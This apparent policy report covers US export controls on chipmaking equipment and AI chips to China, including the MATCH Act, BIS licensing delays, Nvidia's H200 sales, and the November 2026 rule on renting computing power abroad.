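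Chinese factories used the time between rules to buy equipment. Hindustan Times reports that their share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 percent in 2022 to about 40 percent in 2024. The same article cites an estimate that they have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. SEMI, the equipment makers' trade association, estimated that China spent about $50 billion on all chipmaking equipment in 2024, about 35 percent more than in 2023.

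Not all of this was stockpiling, since China was also building many mature-node factories that would have needed machines anyway. But CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), so a ban on new sales would take years to affect them. The machines they already own need constant maintenance, and the same article estimates that Chinese factories' output would start to deteriorate within 12 to 18 months without ASML's servicing.

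### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would use American law to close these gaps if allies did not. Members of both parties introduced it in both chambers of Congress in April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 36 to 8 later that month.

Under the bill, the Commerce and State Departments would list the "chokepoint" machines that China cannot make for itself in volume and at comparable quality, and the Chinese factories to cut off. They would then press allied governments to ban sales of the machines to all of China and to stop supplies to the listed factories. If a government did not comply by the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls itself on that country's exports.

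The bill defines the goods subject to American controls very broadly. They include any foreign machine with any American content, and any machine containing a chip presumed to be made with American technology or equipment. Practically every modern machine contains such a chip.

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) gives allies 150 days, as did the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) as first filed. The substitute taken up by the House committee, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), gives them 240 days.

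| | Senate bill | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Sales of immersion DUV machines to China | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Servicing | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence |
| Named companies | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong, Huawei | None directly; SMIC, CXMT and YMTC through an earlier law |
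| Foreign-owned factories already in China | Exempt from the country-wide ban | Exempt from the country-wide ban |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

Because the bill names companies, it covers much more than advanced chips. Hua Hong, a foundry, makes mostly mature-node chips. The Senate version covers every factory owned by the named firms, their affiliates and their joint-venture partners, whatever the factories produce. It also covers Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment, which could no longer buy foreign parts for their own machines. The House substitute covers the three firms whose chips a 2022 defence law bars federal agencies from buying, and only if they were already under American controls on 1 January 2026. However, Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that a revised version kept all five names.

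The revision also dropped an explicit country-wide ban on cryogenic etching tools, which cut very deep, narrow holes at low temperatures. Tom's Hardware calls the concession narrow because BIS already restricts shipments of those tools to advanced factories.

The bill defines servicing more broadly than any other term, to include repair, calibration, software updates, training and remote advice. The Senate text would refuse licences for servicing, while the House substitute would only require them. However, a reporting clause in the substitute requires officials to certify that allied and American regulators review servicing applications "under the same standard", and the clause before it sets a presumption of denial for sales. If BIS read that presumption as the standard for servicing, the House's softer wording would make little difference to a factory waiting for a spare part.

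On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the MATCH Act in the annual defence bill. According to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, he was the last legislator whose approval it needed. As of 4 December negotiators had not published the final text, and both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, which they have done every year for half a century. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that the negotiators had changed little, but that ASML and others would need American permission to service restricted tools rather than face an outright ban. Hindustan Times gives the allies' deadline as eight months, which could mean either the House's 240 days or the Senate's 150 days plus the full extension.

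### Whether losing service would stop the factories

The case for the bill depends heavily on servicing. ChinaTalk cites experts who think all of China's advanced tools could stop working within a year without foreign engineers and parts. But it also says that ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers in China, and that these engineers would stay if their employers left, probably for higher pay from the factories themselves.

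Parts would be harder to replace. A DUV machine's laser wears out, and replacements come mostly from Cymer, an American company that ASML owns, and Gigaphoton of Japan. The bill does not make clear whether these suppliers could still deliver once ASML's own engineers had left. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might supply some replacements, and unauthorised copies of parts are common in the industry. Chinese etching and film deposition machines are already close to what advanced production requires, but Chinese lithography machines are not, so losing ASML's machines could halt advanced production for years. It would also affect memory and mature-node chips, which Chinese factories make on many of the same machines.

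Cutting off service could also teach China more about the machines. Lithos Graphein, a lithography veteran who writes under a pseudonym, expects the tools would pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company trying to build its own. It could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart. Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of the country's equipment purchases has risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to Hindustan Times. The MATCH Act would speed up a shift already taking place under the existing controls.

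### Sponsors, allies and China

The sponsors of the MATCH Act argue that it would stop adversaries from buying machines they cannot build and would put American companies on equal terms with their competitors (Senator Pete Ricketts's office, *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act*, 2026). The fairness argument has some force, because American toolmakers gave up service work that their competitors kept. The original House cosponsors included John Moolenaar and Democrats such as Jared Golden (Representative Michael Baumgartner's office, *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, 2026). When Politico asked Ricketts whether he would accept milder terms to protect European industry, he said no.

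Dutch foreign minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing on 25 November that his government wants to stop the bill (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). The Dutch mainly object to the United States deciding what a Dutch company may sell, and prefer to judge licences case by case. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma said that "the US is not the boss of Veldhoven", the town where ASML has its headquarters.

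The European Commission joined them publicly at the end of November. Trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said that allies should agree on export controls and not impose them on each other. In private he urged EU ministers to keep their criticism quiet to avoid a reaction in Washington, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting. An official from one EU country said that the White House had responded to European complaints by saying the bill was Congress's idea. Japanese officials and toolmakers were also worried, but left their meetings in Congress thinking that the sponsors might give way on some of the broader provisions.

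The US government has tried to compel allied companies before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American firms and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk considers this a weak parallel to the dispute over chipmaking machines, because the Netherlands and Japan have already negotiated over the machines for years and accept some American jurisdiction over them. The pipeline also affected Europe's energy supply, whereas the machines mainly affect the revenue of a few companies. The Dutch would dispute that last point, since they present the issue as one of sovereignty.

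China's commerce ministry said in September 2024 that it was dissatisfied with the wider Dutch controls and accused Washington of pressing other countries to tighten theirs. IO+ reports that analysts have warned of possible Chinese retaliation against European industrial assets.

### How much ASML could lose

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October 2026 that the restrictions would speed up China's work on competing technology. ASML also has a large amount of revenue at stake, though published figures for its sales to China measure different things. Zhang gives China's share of total net sales in 2025 as 29.1 percent. IO+ gives 33 percent of revenue for the same year, but that is probably China's share of machine sales alone, which ASML reports each quarter. Total net sales also include servicing, parts and upgrades, of which China buys a smaller share. The figures of 15 percent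 for 2022 and 40 percent for 2024 are also shares of machine sales, so comparing them with 29.1 percent would exaggerate the fall since 2024.

ASML expects China to account for about 20 percent of its total net sales in 2026, and the share was 19 percent in the first nine months. Chinese customers may have bought less after stocking up, but the share would also fall if sales elsewhere grew faster.

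Estimates of the possible loss vary just as much. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of sales are at risk. China's 29.1 percent share of ASML's 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion was about €9.5 billion, so the estimate is close to a loss of all ASML's business there. That is an upper limit, because the bill exempts existing foreign-owned factories and leaves out older DUV machines without immersion.

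Dassen has warned that a full servicing ban could cut ASML's revenue by 14 to 15 percent and its operating income by 16 to 17 percent. The lost revenue would equal about three-quarters of ASML's expected sales in China this year, which seems too much for service work alone. The estimate makes more sense if he assumes that customers who cannot get a machine repaired will also stop buying new ones. Under a licence requirement instead of a ban, the loss would depend on how many applications BIS approved.

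## Deciding licence applications

A licence requirement can amount to a ban or to a short delay, depending on how officials handle applications. BIS decides, but the Departments of Defense, State and Energy can each object, and a dispute can go as far as the president.

### The steps and the 90-day limit

An exporter first works out which entry on the Commerce Control List covers its product. If it is unsure, it can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which has 14 days to answer under *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the part of the EAR on licensing procedure. The exporter then files an online application that names the goods, the parties and the intended use. The processing period starts when BIS registers the application. If BIS finds a serious fault that it cannot correct, it returns the application, and the exporter has to file again, with a new processing period.

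BIS has nine days to check the application and decide whether to consult other departments. Defense concentrates on goods that BIS controls for national security or regional stability, which include advanced chips. Energy looks for nuclear uses, and State reviews applications on most grounds, from missile technology to terrorism. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that wants a denial must cite a legal basis. If a department does not reply in time, BIS treats it as having no objection.

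If the departments disagree, the case can go up through three committees.

| Stage | Days allowed |
|---|---|
| BIS checks the application | 9 |
| Other departments make recommendations | 30 |
| Chair of the Operating Committee decides | 14 |
| A department may appeal | 5 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy votes | 11 |
| A department may appeal | 5 |
| Export Administration Review Board, chaired by the Commerce Secretary, votes | 11 |
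| A department may appeal to the president | 5 |
| Total | 90 |

The regulations require BIS to settle an application or refer it to the president within 90 days. But the clock stops while BIS waits for the exporter to answer questions, while officials investigate a buyer abroad, and while BIS consults another government under certain agreements. Applications are not approved automatically when the 90 days run out. The limit comes from the regulations and a 1995 executive order, not from a statute, though exporters often call it statutory. The US Code's passage on that order records only the "sense of Congress" that licensing should be consistent with it. A bipartisan bill described in House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa introduce bipartisan bill to address historic backlog* would direct BIS to decide within 90 days and report to Congress on its record.

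The departments do not always share information. In GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the investigative office of Congress, officials said they had sometimes recommended denial just to start a dispute, because BIS then gives all the departments more information. Defense officials also identified seven licences from which BIS had removed conditions the Operating Committee had agreed. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five, and said these repeated promises the exporter had already made or did not apply to the transaction. It accepted the auditors' recommendation to consult the other departments before changing conditions.

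If BIS intends to refuse, it must tell the exporter why and what changes, if any, might lead it to approve the application. The exporter has 20 days to reply. The refusal normally becomes final on the 45th day, and the exporter then has another 45 days to appeal. An approved licence usually lasts four years and covers a fixed quantity and value. The exporter must tell the buyer about the licence's conditions in writing and keep records of its shipments. BIS can revoke a licence without notice and order the return of goods already on their way.

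Officials judge each application under the licensing policy for the goods and the destination. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant gives a strong reason for an exception. Under case-by-case review, they consider the buyer, the use and the safeguards without presuming either outcome. Firms are less likely to apply when they expect a refusal, so when the Bureau of Industry and Security moved H200-class chips to case-by-case review in January 2026, it expected 100 more applications a year.

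The number of licences granted can change greatly from one administration to the next. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 reports that the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, mostly SMIC and Huawei. From April to December 2025 BIS granted 16, a fall from roughly 525 a year to about 21.

### Waiting times in 2025 and 2026

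BIS processed 37,943 applications in fiscal year 2023, according to GAO. It approved 85 percent and took 38 days on average, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. In calendar year 2025 it processed about 30,500 and took 62 days on average.

Members of the Senate Banking Committee (2026) used this comparison in a July 2026 letter to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and linked the delays to the Commerce Department's loss of about 20 percent of its staff. Staff cuts in 2025 cannot explain most of the rise, however, because BIS reports that the average review time had already reached 60 days in 2024. BIS also says that a 43-day government shutdown slowed reviews in late 2025.

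The average covers only applications that BIS has finished processing, so it leaves out those still waiting, many of them since early 2025. That February the acting head of BIS asked to review licences to make sure they matched the new administration's policy, and licensing officers put some on hold, according to a Semiconductor Industry Association message quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025). The association expected a gradual return to normal. Six months later BIS had stopped and restarted processing several times, and a trade lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *US export licensing has almost become stagnant, former official says* (2025) blamed staff cuts. By the association's figures, licences for chips going to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took 76 days on average in the first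 half of 2025.

In surveys, exporters report much longer waits than the official average. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, surveyed 31 firms between January and March 2026, most of them large and about two-thirds in the semiconductor industry. In its report, *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, 56 percent reported average reviews of more than 180 days and 33 percent more than 300. Firms with China as a primary market reported a median of 210 days, compared with 135 for the other firms, of which there were only seven. Several firms said that applications for China seemed to stop at the last stage while officials waited for instructions from BIS's leaders.

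A second survey, in July 2026, also had 31 respondents and included energy and healthcare firms. Zheng (2026), in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, found that 66 percent had licences pending for at least three months, and 31 percent for one to two years. Zheng wrote for the US-China Business Council, whose members want to sell to China, and the CSIS survey reached firms through trade associations with a similar interest. Firms with bad experiences were probably more willing to answer both surveys. The surveys are good evidence that some applications wait for a year or more, but not of how many do.

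Exporters lose sales to delays even when BIS eventually approves their licences. In the CSIS survey, 54 percent of respondents had lost business or contracts, 42 percent had paid to hold unsold stock and 12 percent had paid penalties for late delivery. Three-quarters of those who disclosed a figure had more than $10 million of exports held up. Zheng reports that 36 percent had lost at least tens of millions of dollars and 73 percent had lost sales to Chinese competitors. Zheng's percentages on losses are all multiples of one-eleventh, which suggests that only 11 or 22 firms answered those questions.

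Neither survey included buyers. A buyer who can get a similar product elsewhere loses little, and 82 percent of the firms that answered Zheng's question about this said their pending licences covered items with comparable alternatives from suppliers outside the United States. A hospital or factory that needs a part for an American machine it already owns may have no alternative. Delays also affect research inside the United States. In Zheng's survey, 35 percent complained of waits for deemed-export licences, which cover foreign employees, and some firms said refusals made it harder to recruit and staff projects.

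Smaller exporters probably suffer more than the surveys show. Several large firms told CSIS they had hired lawyers with personal connections at BIS just to learn where an application stood. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export license processing focusing on national security, safety*, BIS has offered faster processing for exports that are urgent for national security or the safety of life and property, but the risk of losing a customer is not among those grounds.

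The November 2026 rule will add applications to the queue. Data centres that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster. More than half the firms in the CSIS survey reported average waits of twice that long.

### From the H20 to the H200

Licensing decisions can change quickly, as they did for Nvidia's H20 chip. After BIS told Nvidia in April 2025 that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). In July Nvidia said the government had promised to grant licences. In August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from the licensed sales.

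This arrangement had a weak legal basis, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law forbids fees for licence applications. Nvidia told investors in late August that it had licences but had shipped nothing under them, and that the government had not issued a regulation setting out the payment.

China discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July over alleged backdoors in the chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. State media called the H20 unsafe and outdated, and the government barred state-funded data centres from using foreign accelerators. Nvidia reported about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter to October 2025, which would pay for only a few thousand chips.

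In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent. BIS published the licensing terms on 15 January 2026. This time the government collects its share through an import tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but BIS reviews applications case by case only for exports from the United States and keeps a presumption of denial for shipments from other countries. The chips therefore have to enter the United States, where they incur a 25 percent tariff, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, and where a laboratory tests a sample before they go on to China. A tariff on imports avoids the most obvious constitutional objection. But Chinese officials reportedly feared that the stop in the United States could introduce hidden vulnerabilities, according to Engadget's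 *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

China set up its own licensing system in response. The National Development and Reform Commission, its main economic planning agency, approves each purchase. Most US-licensed chips must stay outside mainland China.

### How many H200s have shipped

By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Engadget gives the limit as 75,000 chips per firm, while Tom's Hardware later gave 100,000. Nvidia had delivered none by mid-May, and in July a US official called H200 exports "minimal". By late August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. Tom's Hardware puts the mainland total at 2.5 percent of the 400,000 or more chips that Beijing had let the three largest buyers order in January, but two deliveries of 10,000 would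 be 5 percent of 400,000.

In early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for China's permission to enter the mainland, according to two unnamed sources cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. One source said several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. This puts the official total on the mainland in the tens of thousands, with an unknown number arriving through intermediaries.

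The Hong Kong figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from Hopper, the H200's generation, to China in the quarter to 25 October. At $25,000 to $37,500 per chip, that would be 64,000 to 96,000 chips, while 600,000 would be worth at least $15 billion. Sales in earlier quarters cannot explain the difference if exports were still minimal in July. Nvidia or its distributors may still own much of the stock, or the Hong Kong figure may be too high.

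If it is right, a very large number of H200s already count as exported from the United States to China, because American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason, and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not said whether the halt is permanent. The January policy appears to remain in force, since Morrison Foerster does not list it among the changes made by the November rule.

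### Protecting other buyers

An applicant who wants case-by-case review must certify several things about supply and customers. Without the certificates, or a commitment to provide them before export, BIS presumes denial. The main conditions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, are these:

- **US supply:** the exports will not delay any order from an American customer for any of the applicant's advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times.
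- **Foundry capacity:** the applicant will not divert capacity that foundries would otherwise use for similar or better chips for users in the United States.
- **Volume:** shipments of the product to China and Macau will be no more than 50 percent of its shipments to American customers for use in the United States.
- **Customers:** the buyer is not a military user, screens its own customers, and will not give the models it trains to undisclosed users without BIS's permission.
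- **Testing:** the American laboratory that checks each shipment has no financial stake in the sale.

The customer checks are extensive for a commercial sale. A Chinese cloud company that rents out H200s must tell the American exporter who its intended Chinese customers are, and the exporter passes the list to BIS.

Suppose Nvidia has shipped 800,000 H200s to American customers. It may then send at most half that number, 400,000, to China and Macau. The rule sets the cap in TPP, but for a single model this is the same as counting chips. The count runs from the first American sale to the date of the application. If 150,000 chips have already gone to China, the next licence can cover 250,000, and every two further American sales allow one more. 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would require at least 1.2 million American sales. Nvidia gives BIS its sales figures in confidence, so outsiders cannot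 check them.

The cap allows a lot of computing power. The 400,000 chips in the example have about eight times the TPP that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let many countries each import over three years. The cap is loosest for models that sold well in the United States in the past, even if American buyers have since switched to other models.

It takes no account of what else factories could have made. An H200 carries six stacks of HBM, so 400,000 of them use 2.4 million stacks, enough for 300,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which carry eight each. According to a ratio that the memory maker Micron has used, HBM takes about three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. The capacity behind those stacks could instead have made 16 gigabytes of ordinary memory for each of about 10 million laptops. The processors would need more than 6,000 wafers even if every die worked,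 and each chip takes up space on the packaging lines that TSMC uses for other companies' accelerators.

The other supply conditions cover part of this gap. If a memory shortage caused by H200 production delayed Nvidia's American orders for B200s, Nvidia could not honestly certify that there was no delay. But the foundry condition doesn't mention memory or packaging, and the delay condition covers only the applicant's own customers. Neither would protect an American laptop maker that paid more for memory. Both conditions apply only to users in the United States, so they also wouldn't protect a university in Canada or a hospital in Japan.

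These conditions matter more because Nvidia is making new chips for China, not just selling leftover stock. It had largely stopped making Hopper chips and restarted production for China in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (2026). Only Nvidia and TSMC can know what the factories would have made instead, and BIS relies first on Nvidia's certificate, though it says it will check. The cap doesn't cover weaker chips that need no such licence, even though they also use wafers and memory. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules, at a total list price of over $35 billion, according to Reuters reporting cited by CNA.

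### Whether to sell older chips

Supporters of the sales mainly worry about Chinese competition. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that keeping American firms out of China would help their Chinese rivals. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, said controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials concluded that selling the H200 while withholding newer chips could slow China's push for independence and preserve the American lead. A Chinese laboratory that buys Nvidia chips also keeps writing programs for Nvidia's software, and Huawei loses customers who could have helped it improve its own software.

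Approving licences for older chips meets the same objection as raising any threshold, since these chips still add to China's computing power. Tom's Hardware calls a cluster of 10,000 "genuine frontier-training capacity", comparable to the clusters that trained models of GPT-4's generation, though American laboratories now run systems ten times as large. Customer checks are also hard to enforce once the chips are in China, and they don't address the concern that a civilian laboratory's results will reach the army.

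Much of the disagreement depends on whether Chinese chipmakers lack customers or capacity. If Huawei had unsold accelerators, each imported H200 could take a sale from it. The available evidence suggests that Huawei cannot make enough. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that he had wanted 200,000 Huawei accelerators and received 16,000, according to a leaked transcript that DeepSeek has not confirmed. He put Huawei's total output for the year at about 750,000. The price of an eight-chip H200 server in mainland China roughly tripled in the year to October 2026, to more than 6 million yuan, according to one of CNA's sources. While chips are this scarce, imports mostly add to China's total supply and take few sales from Huawei. That could change once Chinese factories catch up with demand.

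Beijing has also limited the effect that supporters hope for. Chinese officials told companies in July that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training and should prefer Chinese chips for running finished models, according to a report in The Information cited by CNA. This gives China American chips for training, where its own are weakest, and reserves the rest of the market for its own chipmakers. But the rationing suggests that Beijing thinks unlimited imports would harm its chip industry.

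## Chips in third countries and rented computing power

A Chinese company that cannot import H100s can still rent time on them in a data centre abroad, sending its data and programs and receiving the finished model over the internet. The chips never enter China, and until November 2026 no American rule clearly forbade the arrangement.

### Why demand moved to Southeast Asia

From October 2023, sellers needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going. Malaysian or Singaporean companies could still buy these chips without a licence and rent them to Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips, according to a second National Law Review (2026) article on the November rule. Some of those chips served local customers or American cloud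 companies, and smugglers probably sent others to China, so the import figures alone do not show how much of the demand was Chinese.

In 2025, the large Chinese developers Alibaba and ByteDance moved some of their AI training to Singapore and Malaysia after the United States restricted Nvidia's H20 chip that April, according to Financial Times sources cited in Jacobs's *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*. Non-Chinese operators owned and ran the data centres. DeepSeek kept its training in China because it had bought a large stock of Nvidia chips before the bans.

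The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has estimated how much of China's computing power comes from such rentals. Its total includes Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. ServerNews, a Russian technology site, reports that the total for 2026 is equivalent to 4.6 million H100s, of which 1 million, or about 22 percent, are rented abroad. SANA, the Syrian state news agency, gives 23 percent and says Southeast Asia supplies about 75 percent of the rented computing power. SANA is inconsistent about which institute produced its figures, but they are close enough to those in ServerNews to suggest the same study. Together, the two reports imply that data centres in Southeast Asia rent Chinese companies the equivalent of about 750,000 H100s.

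The institute expected rented computing power to reach 2.8 million H100s by the end of 2027, out of a total of 8.8 million. It was urging the government to restrict foreign cloud access, so the forecast is best read as what would happen without new rules.

Other estimates are similar but have changed over time. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* converts each chip into H100s by comparing peak speeds for 8-bit arithmetic, which, like TPP, leaves out memory and software. In April 2026 ChinaTalk put the rented share at more than a third. By November, using a new model, it put the share at about a fifth, according to its *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Smugglers and parties to private rental contracts don't publish their figures, so any estimate depends heavily on assumptions.

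ChinaTalk also estimates that rented chips make up a third of the computing power China can use to train its most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100s. The share is higher for this kind of training because foreign data centres group their chips into much larger clusters than those usually built with Chinese-made chips. If the estimate is right, a limit on renting would affect leading AI laboratories more than the 22 percent figure suggests.

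### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to control where the world's AI chips went. Earlier rules had required licences for exports to named countries. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required them for exports to every country, with exceptions that sorted countries into three tiers.

The top tier had 18 members: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Norway and ten EU countries. Buyers there could import chips without an individual licence. The bottom tier was China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) describes their position as an effective ban. The middle tier included all other countries, among them India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and Switzerland.

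Officials would normally approve licences for a middle-tier country until it reached its cap of about 50,000 H100s over three years. Large operators could get more through two special authorisations:

- **Universal:** a company from the United States or a close ally could build data centres in most of the world under one authorisation. Mondaq reports that it had to keep at least 75 percent of its advanced chips in the United States and allied countries. It could place no more than 7 percent in any one other country.
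- **National:** a company from elsewhere, outside the arms-embargoed countries, could build in specified places up to a specified size.

Small buyers such as universities could use a yearly exemption, which covered about 1,700 H100s per buyer and did not count towards the country's cap. The rule therefore mainly burdened large data centres and governments that wanted to attract them.

BIS also controlled the weights of closed AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations, while exempting models whose developers publish the weights. Anyone with a model's weights can run it without repeating the training, and copying them abroad takes far less time than shipping chips. The control would also have limited renting, because a Chinese laboratory that trained such a model on rented chips in Malaysia would have needed permission to bring the weights home.

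Governments in the middle tier objected that the United States was treating partners as risks. The rule put 17 of the European Union's 27 members in that tier, even though goods move freely between all of them. On the day the rule was announced, the European Commission said that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk, and that it should be able to buy American AI chips without limits. Microsoft argued that countries subject to the caps would turn to Chinese suppliers.

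The American chip industry objected to how the rule was made as well as to its caps. SIA (2025), the trade association for American chipmakers, said that officials had not formally consulted the industry and had relied on inaccurate data. It also rejected BIS's claim that the rule would leave the vast majority of AI technology unaffected. BIS's claim was reasonable if it was counting buyers, because most buy far fewer than 1,700 chips a year. But most chips go to a small number of very large buyers, and the association's members earn their money from them.

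### The gap from May 2025 to November 2026

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, but did not propose a replacement. The older licence requirements for China and most of the Middle East continued.

At the same time, BIS issued a warning about renting out computing power. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the agency told suppliers to treat training AI models for Chinese companies as a red flag, a sign that the chips might serve weapons programmes or military intelligence. A foreign company that trained models for such uses risked being added to the Entity List. Ordinary commercial training was still not clearly illegal.

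The decision also created uncertainty about sales to Chinese companies' own data centres abroad. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that about a year later the Commerce Department said it would enforce licence requirements for those sales. The department did not require the companies to stop using chips they had already received, and it let suppliers continue servicing them.

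The delay may have been deliberate. Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that BIS could already have restricted the renting of computing power through conditions on export licences, but had not done so. Allowing Chinese companies to rent gave American officials some view of what they were doing, kept them as customers for American technology, and left the United States with a restriction it could impose later.

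### The November 2026 rule, step by step

In November 2026 BIS published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a rule that calls AI "Super Intelligence", as an executive order now requires. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that departments disagreed about issuing it.

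Suppose a Malaysian company runs a data centre in Johor and wants 5,000 more H200s. It plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI company.

Since 19 November, BIS has required sellers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the use. The Commerce Secretary can add countries. Officials consider national security, the strength of the country's own export controls and its cooperation with BIS. Shipments already on their way could continue under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days.

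Recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt, as long as the seller reports each month's shipments by the first business day of the next month. According to National Law Review, the report includes the companies involved and their parents, any additional users, the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date.

The Chinese customer triggers a separate requirement, which applies to data centres in every foreign country. The seller needs a licence if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, companies from Macau or the 22 arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. A thousand H200s provide 15.8 million. The limit counts only the computing power these companies can use, so a larger data centre could rent them 700 H200s and stay below it.

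This second requirement also applies to American cloud companies. If one of them owned the Johor data centre, its supplier would not need the Malaysian licence but would still need a licence to serve the Chinese customer on that scale.

The Malaysian company cannot avoid the limit by splitting the customer's work between two buildings. BIS adds together "linked data centers", which share computing resources and workloads, even if their only connection is digital. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

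The seller must also obtain the data centre operator's checks on its customers and be able to show them to BIS. The checks must cover whether anyone in an arms-embargoed country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the operator does not supply enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use until the seller resolves the doubt. According to Holland & Knight, the rule can also apply to a customer from another country that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one.

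These duties continue after delivery. The seller must tell the Malaysian company that it will need BIS's permission if it later begins supplying computing power above the limit. This applies even to chips bought second-hand.

Data centres that were already above the limit have until 17 February 2027, the end of a 90-day period, to obtain a licence, according to BIS guidance of 1 December cited in Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. BIS decides these applications case by case. Operators that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions".

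The only exception for a civilian use covers "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products, services and content. Data centres may provide any amount of computing power for these systems if the supplier files a report with BIS. A Chinese online shop could rent 2,000 H200s to decide which shoes to show each customer. It could not use those chips for a chatbot that answers questions about the shoes, because the exception excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software. There is no exception for medical research, weather forecasting or translation.

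The rule also tightens the checks that foundries make on chip designers.

#### The United Arab Emirates

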